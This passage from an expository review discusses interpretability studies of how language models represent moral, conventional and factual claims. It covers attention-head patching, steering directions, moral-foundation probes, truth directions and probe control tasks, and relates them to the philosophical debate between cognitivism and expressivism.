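- If they respond to the word, they should be active whenever a prompt ends in "is morally", even after a phrase about the weather, and inactive when the word is missing.

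### The pairs

The study uses minimal pairs of short phrases, in which one version is better than the other by some standard. The table gives an example of each kind of pair and the number that passed the annotators' check.

| Standard | Better version | Change in the worse version | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morals | Comforting a crying child at the playground | "Mocking" | 80 |
| Prudence | Inspecting the tent before the first camping trip | "Forgetting" | 37 |
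| Etiquette | Greeting the host when you arrive at a party | "Avoiding" | 22 |
| Taste | Trimming the hedges in front of a historic mansion | "Hacking" | 24 |
| Evidence | Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it | "Trusting" | 24 |
| None (descriptive) | The harvest after a season of steady rain | "severe drought" | 40 |

The annotators rated 242 pairs, of which 227 were kept. They scored how much the difference in each pair was a moral matter, on a scale from 0 to 3. The mean was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the 107 pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence. The clearest name for these 107 is "pairs about other norms", since moral claims are normative too.

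Each phrase appeared in two main prompts. Both began with the same two sentences, one calling a sunny day good and the other calling a flat tyre bad, which made the model more likely to continue with a word of praise or criticism. One prompt then ended in "is morally" and the other in "is". The 14 models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Seven were base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and the other seven were their post-trained versions, which received the same raw text, without chat formatting.

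### A head's share of the effect

Liga and colleagues had already searched each model for heads that affect moral answers, using an older set of 73 moral and 32 descriptive pairs. They kept the ten heads in each model whose effect on the moral pairs most exceeded their effect on the descriptive pairs. If any heads in these models are specifically moral, this search had a good chance of finding them.

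They then tested the ten heads on the new pairs. For pair i and head h, let e(i,h) be the change in the score of the worse version when head h's output comes from the better version. The head's share is its part of the total for that pair:

share(i,h) = |e(i,h)| / Σ |e(i,h′)|, where the sum runs over all heads h′ in the model.

Suppose a model had only three heads. They change the score by 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02 on the pair about the crying child, and by 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 on the pair about the host. Each effect is twice as large on the first pair, but the heads' shares of the total effect are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on both.

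In the older search, 442 of the 512 heads in Llama-3.2-1B (86%) had a significantly larger effect on moral pairs than on descriptive ones. Averaged over all heads, the effects were 2.25 times as large on the moral pairs. It is hard to believe that so many heads are devoted to morals. When Liga and colleagues corrected the comparison by replacing the descriptive pairs with 81 pairs about other norms that also ended in "is morally", the ratio fell to 1.03.

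The main result is the ten heads' average share on one kind of pair divided by their average share on another, pooled over the models:

| Comparison | With "morally" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Morals against other norms | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Other norms against things (the harvest) | 1.19 | 1.21 |
| Morals against things | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| Other norms against events in a person's life | 1.11 | 1.00 |

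The confidence interval for the ratio of the heads' effect on moral pairs to their effect on other norms is 0.92 to 1.07 with the word "morally" in the prompt and 0.84 to 0.96 without it. So without "morally", the heads affect moral pairs slightly less than the rest, the opposite of what heads specialised for morality would show. Liga and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as too small a difference to matter. When they removed the prompt's two opening sentences, the ratio was 1.12, slightly in favour of morals. But replacing "morally" with "socially" still gave 1.08, so most of that small excess doesn't depend on a moral word.

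The heads don't depend on the word "morally" either. Without it, their share was still four to five times that of ten randomly chosen heads. The remaining explanation is normative judgment in general, although the last row of the table complicates it.

### Winning the raffle

All 40 descriptive pairs are about things, such as harvests and strawberries, while the other pairs describe someone's actions. The heads' larger share on norms could therefore come from the mention of a person. To test this, Liga and colleagues wrote pairs in which something good or bad happens to someone and nobody is to blame, such as winning or losing the raffle at the village fair. Language models, rather than the human annotators, checked these pairs, and 58 remained.

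Without "morally", the heads had the same share on these pairs as on the pairs about other norms. The difference of about a fifth was entirely between pairs about people and pairs about things. With "morally", the raffle pairs fell halfway between those two groups, perhaps because "Winning the raffle is morally" is an odd thing to say.

So the heads seem to help the model judge whether something is good or bad, especially for a person, largely regardless of whether a norm is involved. This doesn't quite match the distinction between normative and other claims. "Winning the raffle is good" is normative in the wide sense because it calls something good, even though nobody ought to have done anything. "The harvest is good" is normative in the same sense. Nearly every prompt in the study asks for an evaluation, and the prompts differ in what the model has to evaluate.

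One control used a different task, in which the model had to pick which of two options contained a given word. Removing the ten heads reduced its preference for the right answer by 6 to 7%, about the same as removing ten random heads (5 to 6%).

### Removing the heads and adding a direction

Liga and colleagues removed the ten heads by replacing their output with its average. The models' preference for the better version of a moral pair then fell by a median of 23% with "morally" and 18% without it. For other norms, it fell by 28% and 21%. Removing ten random heads lowered the preference by about 1%. The ten heads therefore have a large effect for such a small group (2% of the heads in Llama-3.2-1B), but the models kept more than three quarters of their moral preference without them.

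The heads also matter for text that the researchers did not write. The researchers took 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, half of them acceptable, such as training an enormous dog to shake hands, and half unacceptable, such as smothering a crying baby. Removing the heads reduced the difference in score between the two halves by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for random heads. The result was less clear when models chose between "Option A" and "Option B" instead of producing a word like "good". In that test, removing the ten heads had a larger effect than removing any of the random sets in only about half of the models. Some of what the heads do may therefore be to put a verdict into evaluative words.

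The steering results provide a second check, since there could be a moral component elsewhere in the network. Liga and colleagues took the pairs about non-moral norms, subtracted the average hidden state of the worse versions from that of the better versions, and added the resulting direction to the hidden state three quarters of the way through the network. In all 14 models, this raised the verdict on moral, other normative and descriptive phrases by 40 to 240% of the usual difference between the versions of a pair. An approval direction calculated from phrases about topics such as parties and camping trips therefore also makes a model judge mocking a child more favourably. The same calculation on moral pairs gives a similar direction, with a cosine of 0.72 to 0.94 between the two, where 1 would mean they point exactly the same way.

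Each attention head's share of the work was similar in base and post-trained models. On the older moral pairs, the shares across all heads in a base model correlated at 0.87 to 0.97 with those in its post-trained version. This may be the study's most important result for the question of what text can teach, because it means that the common mechanism for telling good from bad is already present after pretraining.

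### What the models can tell about the standard

Liga and colleagues tested whether the models could tell the five standards apart, since a model that used the same heads for theft and bad manners might be unable to. Each prompt gave five example sentences that introduced suitable words for each standard, then ended in "is a matter of". Among the words for the five standards, the models gave the highest probability to the one the annotators had chosen in 81 to 92% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 20% for guessing.

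Phrases about morals mention children and strangers more often than phrases about camping do, so vocabulary might explain this success. To test that, the researchers wrote 23 twin pairs of phrases, in which the same carelessness endangers someone else in one phrase and oneself in the other. For example, a driver sets off without fastening her child's seat belt or without fastening her own. In 84% of the twin pairs, the models gave more probability to the moral words for the phrase about endangering someone else. A classifier trained on the hidden states for the main pairs picked out that phrase in 90% of the twin pairs.

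The distinction between moral and other norms is also present inside the models when the prompt doesn't require it. For the eight models with up to three billion parameters, Liga and colleagues used a Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates from the hidden state at a middle layer which words the model is likely to produce, treating the remaining layers as a single linear step. Even when the expected answer was only "good" or "bad", the lens showed a higher probability for moral words after moral phrases than after phrases about other norms. At the best layer, a randomly chosen moral phrase scored higher than a randomly chosen phrase about another norm 95 to 99% of the time.

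The lens also gives a direction for the moral words. In seven of the eight models, removing this direction from the hidden state, or swapping it for another standard's direction, weakened the model's preference for the better version of moral pairs by 2 to 11%. Preferences on other pairs fell by less or not at all.

### How both can be true

It may seem strange that a model has this information and barely uses it in its verdicts. A simplified picture of the hidden state makes it less so. Suppose that at some layer the hidden state is

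h = g·v + s,

where v is the shared direction for approval, g is a number for how good the act is, and s is a vector that depends on the standard. To decide between "good" and "bad", the later layers take the dot product of h with v. If v has length 1, this gives g + s·v. For the two versions of a pair, s is the same, so it cancels out, and the preference is just the difference between their values of g. A probe can nevertheless read s from the same hidden state, and the model can use it when a prompt asks what the phrase is a matter of. A school register works similarly if it has one column for the mark and another for the subject. The same sum gives the average mark in French and in physics, and nobody would conclude that the school can't tell them apart.

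If this picture were exactly right, removing the direction for the moral words would not affect the preference. A loss of 2 to 11% means either that later layers use the standard a little, for example to strengthen a moral verdict, or that s differs slightly between the two versions, since mocking a child is perhaps more obviously a moral matter than comforting one. Some of the models' answers fit the first explanation. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, the preference was larger for the twin that endangered someone else, and it was never smaller.

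Liga and colleagues found another sign that the two kinds of information are separate. They subtracted the average hidden state for other norms from the average for moral phrases and added the result to the models' hidden states. All 14 models became more likely to call something a moral matter when asked. But in the prompt that ended in "is", the same addition lowered every kind of verdict, and its effect was not specific to the moral pairs.

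It also shows fairly little when a model labels something as a matter of manners, only that it connects a party host with the word "politeness". It doesn't show whether the model also represents that a host can waive the rule about greetings, or that another society might not have the rule. The questions Turiel asked children were closer to these.

### Etiquette

Of the other norms, etiquette depends most on convention and has the fewest pairs. After filtering by the annotators' ratings, 22 pairs remained, and for 18 of them at least four of the five annotators saw etiquette as the main standard. The 22 pairs had a mean moral rating of 0.3 out of 3.

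One of the study's extra checks compared moral pairs with each of the other norms separately. Across all the extra checks, the ratio of the heads' shares stayed between 0.95 and 1.12 with "morally" and between 0.86 and 1.03 without it, so etiquette did not stand out as relying on different heads. But with only 18 pairs, a modest difference could easily go unnoticed. The seat-belt twins don't help, because they compare morals with prudence, not etiquette. The models may well recognise etiquette by its vocabulary, such as words about parties and hosts.

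The example in the table is also something people would call rude nearly anywhere. A guest who avoids the host may hurt the host's feelings, so the example involves some harm as well as a broken convention. "Wearing white to a funeral" would be a purer example of a convention, because it is right in some countries and wrong in others.

Liga and colleagues list further limits. All the pairs are short English phrases. Five lay annotators judged them, and their agreement shows that people see the intended difference, but not that this difference matches a philosophical classification. The study measures single words of praise and criticism rather than explanations or behaviour. Patching shows that a head can change the model's answer, but not what the head computes.

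### Two ways to find morality by mistake

Some of the study's most useful results concern mistakes in method that other researchers could easily make. In the first search, for example, autoencoder features that seemed to respond to moral prompts had turned out to respond to the word "morally". The new pairs confirmed this in all 14 autoencoders. The features were 70 to 99% as active for descriptive phrases ending in "is morally", such as the one about the harvest, as for real moral phrases. Removing the word from moral phrases cut the features' activity to between 1 and 33% of its earlier level.

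The researchers also looked for features that separate moral pairs from pairs about other norms. For comparison, they counted the features that separate two of the other norms from the remaining two. With "morally" in the prompt, the moral count was higher than the comparison count in 12 of 14 autoencoders, but without the word it was higher in only 3. "Morally" may bring out something special about moral content, or any such word may bring out the phrases it suits. When "socially" replaced "morally", etiquette stood apart from the other non-moral norms in 5 autoencoders, but it did so in none with "morally" or with no such word. Part of the apparent moral category may therefore come from a good match between the phrase and the question.

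The other mistake is to select a component and test it on the same examples. In an early trial, the share of one head in layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B was 2.4 times as large on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms, although both ended in "is morally". Its share on other norms was no larger than on neutral prompts. The head looked specific to morals, but the search had chosen it for its effect on those same moral pairs, and the pairs about other norms also had larger edits. On the new pairs, no model's ten heads had a ratio above 1.27 with any of the three prompts.

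To measure the effect of selection alone, Liga and colleagues chose ten new heads using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half, then did the same with the pairs about other norms. With "morally" in the prompt, the heads chosen on moral pairs favoured moral pairs by a factor of 1.04, and the heads chosen on other norms favoured other norms by a factor of 1.01. Without that word, the factors were 0.99 and 1.12. Hardly any moral advantage remained when the heads were chosen and tested on different pairs.

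### Directions for moral foundations

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, reached a conclusion that sounds quite different. They started from Moral Foundations Theory, according to which people's moral judgments draw on several partly independent concerns. The five they studied are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A rival theory reduces all moral judgment to perceived harm.

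Each moral foundation had about 200 short scenes, some from Scott Clifford's collection and others written by a language model and checked by people. The direction for a foundation is the average hidden state for its scenes minus the average for scenes that only breach a social norm. These directions were computed in seven base models and their post-trained versions, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

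Yu and colleagues tested whether the directions apply to ordinary writing, using Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. They measured how far the labelled posts lay from a baseline along the matching direction, in units of the scores' spread. All 35 combinations of a base model and a foundation showed some separation, with distances from 0.16 to 0.71. They conclude that separate moral foundations emerge from predicting text alone.

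The separation is mostly small. The best case is sanctity in Qwen2.5-7B, with a distance of 0.71. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a labelled post would score higher than a baseline post 69% of the time at that distance, where 50% is chance. For loyalty, the median distance of 0.24 corresponds to about 57%. In base Llama-3.1-8B, the labelled posts scored below the baseline in a third of the layers.

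These distances are probably also too high, because Yu and colleagues chose the layer with the largest separation and reported the separation of the same posts at that layer. With dozens of layers to choose from, the largest value is likely to be partly luck. They also measured each post-trained model at the layer where its base model had the largest separation, which favors the base model. This could explain part of the drop in Qwen2.5-7B, where separation fell for all five foundations, by 0.09 to 0.34. The increases are more convincing because they go against this bias. Separation rose by 0.35 for care in Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.25 for sanctity in Mistral-7B.

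People rate Clifford's original social-norm scenes, such as a man putting ketchup on his salad, as hardly wrong at all. A direction from these scenes to scenes of cruelty could therefore represent either morality or how bad something is. Separating the two would require breaches of convention as serious as the moral violations. The paper also describes its baseline for the Reddit posts in two ways, as posts without the label and as social norms, so it is unclear how far the Reddit test concerns convention.

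Yu and colleagues steered the models along the directions and measured how their answers to a questionnaire about moral foundations changed. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's score rose almost linearly with the strength of the steering, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it. Post-training made some models easier to steer, raising the slope from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B, but it reduced the slope by a factor of two to four in the Qwen models. Here too, they chose the layer by how well the scores responded. Each slope also describes only the foundation being steered, so steering that raised all five scores, as a shared direction for approval might, would produce such slopes too.

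### What the foundations have in common

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measures how the directions for different moral foundations relate to each other in three base models from the OLMo family. It adds a sixth foundation, liberty. For each foundation, a language model wrote 40 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, with similar length, grammar and topic. The foundation's direction comes from the weights of a probe trained to tell the moral sentences from the neutral ones.

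The measure is the cosine between two directions, averaged over the 15 pairs of foundations. The average would be close to 1 if the network had only one detector for everything moral, and about 0 if the foundations had nothing in common. It was 0.26 in a middle layer of OLMo-2 1B, and between 0.23 and 0.27 in all the layers where the directions were stable.

We can picture each direction as a common part and a part of its own:

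dᵢ = a·m + √(1 − a²)·fᵢ

Here m is the common direction, the fᵢ are at right angles to m and to each other, and every vector has length 1. The cosine between any two foundations' directions is then a². So a is √0.26, or about 0.51, which means the common part makes up roughly a quarter of each direction's squared length and the rest is specific to that foundation.

To find out whether the common part is moral, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral directions in the same way, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their average cosine was 0.013, so the method does not always produce a common part. But this is a weak comparison, because tense and topic are largely unrelated, while betrayal, cruelty and cheating are all bad. A fairer baseline would be six related non-moral concepts, such as six kinds of bad luck or six breaches of etiquette. Reblitz-Richardson identifies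 emotionally charged but non-moral sentences as the missing control.

A replication with 30 of Clifford's scenes gave higher averages, between 0.42 and 0.62, but it compared all six foundations with one common set of neutral sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson compared the non-moral concepts with a common neutral set, in a smaller model, their average rose from 0.013 to 0.53. The replication therefore adds little evidence of anything specifically moral.

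The common part appears early in training. In OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine rose from 0.06 at the start to 0.34 by step 5,000, then declined slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000. None of these models had post-training, so their structure must come from text.

Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this grouping and concluded that the structure reflects which moral ideas occur in similar text in the corpus. The test could not have given strong evidence for the theory, because six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten.

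The claim about corpus statistics is also an inference, since the paper reports no counts from the training text. The main evidence for it is that care and sanctity fell into the same cluster in 10 of 16 layers, possibly because both are about protecting something. But in the two stable layers for which the paper reports every cosine similarity, care is closer to fairness (0.26 and 0.25) than to sanctity (0.23 and 0.20). Clustering may have grouped care with sanctity mainly because the other foundations were more similar to each other.

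### Whether the studies conflict

Liga and colleagues found a direction shared by every verdict, a second study found five separate moral directions, and a third found six directions that overlap by about a quarter. These results are compatible if we distinguish a verdict from its subject. The shared direction runs from bad acts to good ones, while the others run from one subject to another, for example from odd behaviour to disloyalty, or from neutral sentences to moral ones. All three studies found that hidden states contain information about the subject.

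This also weakens the claim by Yu and colleagues that their directions support a theory of several moral foundations over one based on harm. Theft and arson are both wrong because they harm people, and a probe could surely tell sentences about them apart. One would expect separate directions for different subjects, whatever makes the acts wrong.

The steering results look harder to reconcile. Adding a foundation's direction reliably changed moral answers, but removing the direction for moral words reduced performance by only a few per cent. These are different tests, however, because a strong push can change an answer through a direction that the model hardly uses by itself. The questionnaire also measures how much weight a model gives to care or loyalty in general, which could change without affecting how it judges a particular act. To settle the matter, researchers could add the foundation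 directions while a model judges the pairs about crying children and party hosts, and see whether its moral verdicts change more than its verdicts about manners.

The two larger studies found opposite patterns in how post-training changes Llama-3.1-8B and the Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. In one, post-training made the Llama model easier to steer and both Qwen models harder to steer. In the other, the total effect of the heads on moral pairs fell by 14% in the Llama model and rose by 13% and 20% in the Qwen models. Neither ease of steering nor the heads' total effect can therefore be a simple measure of how much moral structure post-training adds.

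### Norms without conventional facts

None of these studies includes a claim like "Bishops move diagonally" or "This note is worth ten euros". Liga and colleagues compare norms with other norms and with good and bad events, and Yu and colleagues compare moral violations with breaches of social norms. Reblitz-Richardson compares moral sentences with neutral ones but doesn't ask why the neutral ones hold. These studies all address the ought question but barely address the acceptance question.

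The shared heads probably have little to do with telling conventional claims from natural ones. How a bishop moves is neither good nor bad, and the heads mattered no more than random ones in a word-finding task that gave the model nothing to evaluate. A network could judge manners and morals with the same ten heads and still represent elsewhere that players could change the rules of chess by agreement, while nobody could change the solubility of salt by agreement.

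## Whether moral claims are represented as true or false

The heads that Liga and colleagues studied help a model judge acts as good or bad, but a model could make such judgments without treating "Stealing is wrong" as true. Someone who groans at the news of a burglary also judges the act, but the groan is neither true nor false. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people's moral sentences mainly express reactions, as a groan does, or make claims that can be true or false, as "Salt is soluble" does.

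### Statements and attitudes

Cognitivists hold that moral sentences state something true or false. Mackie's error theory, which holds that no moral claim is true, is therefore a cognitivist view. Expressivists hold that moral sentences express an attitude, such as disapproval. A. J. Ayer defended an early version of this view in 1936. He argued that "Stealing money is wrong" states nothing true or false, and that the speaker might as well have said "Stealing money!!" in a tone of horror. Expressivism explains why people who call an act wrong usually feel some reluctance to do it.

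Expressivism has more trouble with longer sentences. Consider this argument:

1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

Anyone who accepts 1 and 2 has to accept 3. Cognitivists can easily explain why, because "lying is wrong" states the same thing in both premises, and if both premises are true, so is the conclusion. An expressivist can say that premise 1 expresses disapproval of lying. But someone who sees nothing wrong with lying can also assert premise 2, so "lying is wrong" doesn't express disapproval there. If the words mean something different in each premise, the argument is invalid in the same way as "A river has a bank, and a bank lends money, so a river has something that lends money." Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach problem, after Gottlob Frege and Peter Geach.

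Simon Blackburn replied in the 1980s that premise 2 expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes, namely disapproving of lying but not of getting your brother to lie. Someone who accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion then has a combination of attitudes that he disapproves of. Critics object that such a person, like a glutton who despises gluttony, fails by his own standards but doesn't contradict himself. Expressivists have since developed more elaborate accounts of consistency among attitudes, and philosophers still disagree about whether any of these accounts works.

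Blackburn also thinks that expressivists can call moral claims true, because "It is true that lying is wrong" merely repeats that lying is wrong. The dispute is therefore hard to settle from a model's answers. Under both theories, people would use "true" and "if" with moral sentences in the ordinary way, so a model could learn to complete the argument about lying whichever theory is right. Researchers can instead examine whether a model's hidden states separate correct from incorrect moral claims in the same way as they separate true from false factual claims.

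### Finding a truth direction

To find a truth direction, researchers collect statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", along with false ones, and usually record the hidden state at the final full stop. The simplest method, as with other directions, is to subtract one average from the other:

θ = (average hidden state of true statements) − (average hidden state of false statements)

A new statement with hidden state x then gets the score σ(θ·x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The score is 0.88 when θ·x is 2 and 0.12 when it is −2.

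Marks and Tegmark did much to establish this approach in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They used patching to find hidden states that affect whether a model continues "This statement is:" with "TRUE" or "FALSE". The directions they found for separating true statements from false ones also worked on new topics and sentence structures, and moving hidden states along these directions made models more likely to call false statements true. But they chose simple, uncontroversial statements for some of their datasets. Nearly everyone with an opinion about where Paris is has the correct one, so a direction that tracked wide acceptance rather than truth could have passed much the same tests.

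Another early method, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. It pairs each statement with its negation and looks for a direction along which the two scores add up to 1:

p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) = 1

A second condition rules out giving every statement 0.5. Truth meets both conditions, but so do other properties. If 95% of people believe a statement and the other 5% believe its negation, those shares also add up to 1. Levinstein and Herrmann raised this kind of objection in *Still no lie detector for LLMs* (2023), noting that a probe might detect commonly held beliefs.

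### Negation, new material and context

Levinstein and Herrmann also found that probes failed on negated statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, traced this failure through the 32 layers of a post-trained Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on sentences like the one about Paris classified such sentences almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But in layers 4 to 10 it got negated sentences almost entirely backwards, scoring "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. A probe that only detected whether the city and the country belong together would make the same mistake. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same sentences handled negation well. A test of moral claims also needs negated ones, because a probe might otherwise detect only that "stealing" and "wrong" often occur together.

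Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) warned in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* that a probe trained on one or a few datasets may pick up the quirks of those datasets. Such probes lost about 25% of their accuracy on other datasets, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets did much better.

A probe's score for a statement also depends on the text before it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this with answers to school science questions, such as which month has the shortest days in New York. They placed premises before the answers, for example that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in its winter. With one probe on Llama-2-7B, answers scored 0.50 on average without premises, 0.78 when the premises supported them and 0.24 when the premises contradicted them. Those shifts are reasonable, but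 unrelated premises and strings of random characters moved the scores about as far. Training the probe on examples with premises reduced the effect of irrelevant text to a little over half that of relevant premises.

Schouten and colleagues also changed the hidden states of the premises in Llama-2-13B. When they pushed a premise towards "false", the score of statements it supported fell by up to about ten percentage points. Researchers could do the same with the argument about lying, pushing "Lying is wrong" towards "false" and checking whether the conclusion's score falls. If it did, the model would probably be using similar mechanisms for moral and factual inferences, though an expressivist could accept that too.

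Telling a model to adopt a political persona can change how probes score disputed claims. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, trained truth probes on uncontroversial statements from Wikipedia, without any instruction, and then told Llama-3.1-8B to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican. For disputed factual claims that liberals tend to endorse, the main probe's median score was 0.86 without an instruction, 0.98 for the liberal persona and well below 0.5 for the conservative one. The instruction doesn't change whether these claims are true, so the probe's scores at least partly reflected the persona's views. Scores from separate probes for moral acceptability also shifted, with the median for conservative moral positions between 0.03 and 0.21 for the liberal persona and between 0.67 and 0.97 for the conservative one, depending on the probe.

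Many conservative factual claims still scored as untrue even for the conservative persona, which rarely denied climate change. The probes also remained accurate on most ordinary facts, but a probe that followed the persona's views would too, because liberals and conservatives agree about those facts.

### From facts to fiction and ethics

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest existing test of whether a truth direction carries over to moral claims. It compares five kinds of statement: definitions, logical truths, empirical facts ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"), statements about fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical judgements. For the ethical judgements, a user describes an action from the ETHICS collection, and the assistant replies "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". The test uses 4,000 ethical statements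 and about 1,200 of each other kind.

In a post-trained Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four. Ying and colleagues measured this by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would give 0.5. A probe trained on definitions, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

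In the moral part of the test, the correct reply about a cruel act is "This is wrong". As long as good and bad acts each appear with both replies, a probe that only detected good acts or approving words would do no better than chance, so the direction from bad to good that all verdicts share can't explain the result by itself. But wide acceptance can explain it. Ying and colleagues asked a language model for "basic, widely-known facts", and the ETHICS labels record ordinary moral opinion, so the "true" statements in both sets are the ones most people would accept.

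The fictional statements show that the probes don't just detect what is true of the real world, since Frodo isn't real. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) instead classes fictional statements, such as one about Bikini Bottom, as neither true nor false. The two approaches may be compatible, because AUROC only compares statements within a set. True statements about Frodo could score higher than false ones even if both scored well below "Paris is in France". The same could happen with moral claims, so researchers should report the scores themselves as well as how well they separate.

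Another of their tests separated truth from what was expected in context. The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so false statements were the expected ones. A probe that tracked expectation would have an AUROC near 1, and one that tracked truth would have one near 0. The probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither consistently.

These probes may also pick up several directions. After Ying and colleagues removed the information that distinguishes true from false in one kind of statement, new probes still worked on the kind they were trained on but failed on some of the others. Steering along a direction shared by all kinds slightly weakened Llama-8B's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while steering along most of the specialised directions strengthened it. So even if a probe finds a direction common to factual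 and moral claims, the model may not rely on it.

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, tested whether a direction found from value judgments also applies to factual ones. They asked a post-trained Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and found the direction along which its hidden states varied most. They then had it judge facts about alphabetical order. The positions of these judgments along the value direction correlated at 0.995 with their positions along a direction found from the factual task. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if true and false statements form two tight clusters, any two directions that separate the clusters will give correlated positions, even if the directions are far from parallel.

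Their steering experiments are better evidence of a link. Pushing the model along the value direction made it produce wrong factual answers with made-up reasons, for example that "ice" comes before "house" because i comes before h. Lu and colleagues think the direction combines what is good with what is true. But the direction might only represent agreement, since people can agree with a policy as well as with a factual claim. Expressivists could accept that interpretation, because they don't deny that people can agree with moral claims.

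### Separating truth from acceptance

Nobody seems to have tested a factual truth direction on claims about law, etiquette or the rules of games. A proper test would start with natural facts for which truth and acceptance come apart, including common misconceptions and little-known truths. After training a probe on these, researchers would apply it unchanged to conventional facts, norm reports and normative claims, each with its negation. They would also survey people to find the share a who accept each claim, and calculate the log probability ℓ that the model assigns to the sentence. They could then fit

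score = b₀ + b₁t + b₂a + b₃ℓ,

where t is 1 for true claims and 0 for false ones. A large b₁ would mean that the score follows truth even among claims that are equally popular and equally probable as text.

This is possible for conventional facts because people can be wrong about them. Many people in England believe that couples who live together for long enough have a "common-law marriage", but the law does not recognise one. Normative claims, however, have no agreed values of t to put into the formula, so researchers can estimate how far the score follows acceptance and sentence probability, but not how far it follows moral truth.

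*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) sorts 4,407 everyday statements into 3,191 normative ones and 1,216 about how the world is. Researchers could use these statements to study how models represent moral claims, but they would first have to separate morals from conventions, because the normative category includes both treating others as you would like to be treated and not wearing a bathing suit to the office.

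The table shows what score to expect if the probe detects truth, wide acceptance, or acceptance in the present context.

| Statement and context | Truth | Wide acceptance | Acceptance in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon", in an astronomy lecture | Low | High | Low |
| "A day on Mercury is longer than its year", in the same lecture | High | Low | High |
| "Paris is in France", in a story where it is in Spain | High | High | Low |
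| "Hurting a cat for fun is wrong", in an ordinary conversation | Disputed | High | High |
| The same claim, in the diary of a man who enjoys cruelty | Disputed | High | Low |

If a probe passes the tests of truth detection in the first three rows and also scores the claim about the cat highly in both contexts, the model would represent this moral claim much as it represents facts. That result would fit both cognitivism and Blackburn's expressivism, according to which people call moral claims true in the ordinary way. If the score instead varied with opinion surveys or with which character is speaking, the model would have learned how people treat the claim, and the probe would be poor evidence of anything else.

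If a truth direction failed to carry over to moral claims, that would not support expressivism either. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions become unreliable when the model has to compute intermediate results, as in "(37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13", even though this equation doesn't express an attitude. Scores near the middle would be more interesting, but the model might just be unsure. Researchers could check this by comparing moral claims with open factual questions, such as whether there is life on Jupiter's moon Europa.

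None of these results would show whether hurting a cat for fun really is wrong. If people would write the same text in a world without moral facts, the probe would give the claim the same score there.

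## Experiments that could settle the question

Experiments could show whether a model has learned that people treat "Hurting a cat for fun is wrong" differently from a traffic rule. None has yet, mainly because the test sentences about morals, manners and facts also differed in topic and vocabulary, and because a successful probe is weak evidence that a model represents a distinction.

### What a probe can learn by itself

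A probe is trained, so it may memorise the labels instead of reading them from the hidden state. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, to identify nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. They then randomly assigned one of the 45 part-of-speech tags to each word in the vocabulary and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. The random tags are unrelated to how the words are used, so a probe can only memorise which tag goes with which word.

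A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity. It was 4.5 points for the probe with a hidden layer and 26.0 for the linear one, so the linear probe's success is much better evidence about ELMo.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises this control for being too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the best possible model for the task simply memorises the vocabulary.

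The greater danger for a probe of claims' status is that it learns their topics instead. A control used in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) might help. The probes in that study predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC on average in the two models.

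Researchers could train a control probe on status labels (natural, conventional or normative) shuffled within each topic. Suppose that 90% of the claims about money in a test set are conventional and 90% of the claims about chemistry are natural. Shuffling within topics keeps these proportions, so the control probe can still score 90% by recognising the topic. If a probe trained on the real labels scores 93%, only three percentage points come from differences between claims on the same topic.

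### From information to representation

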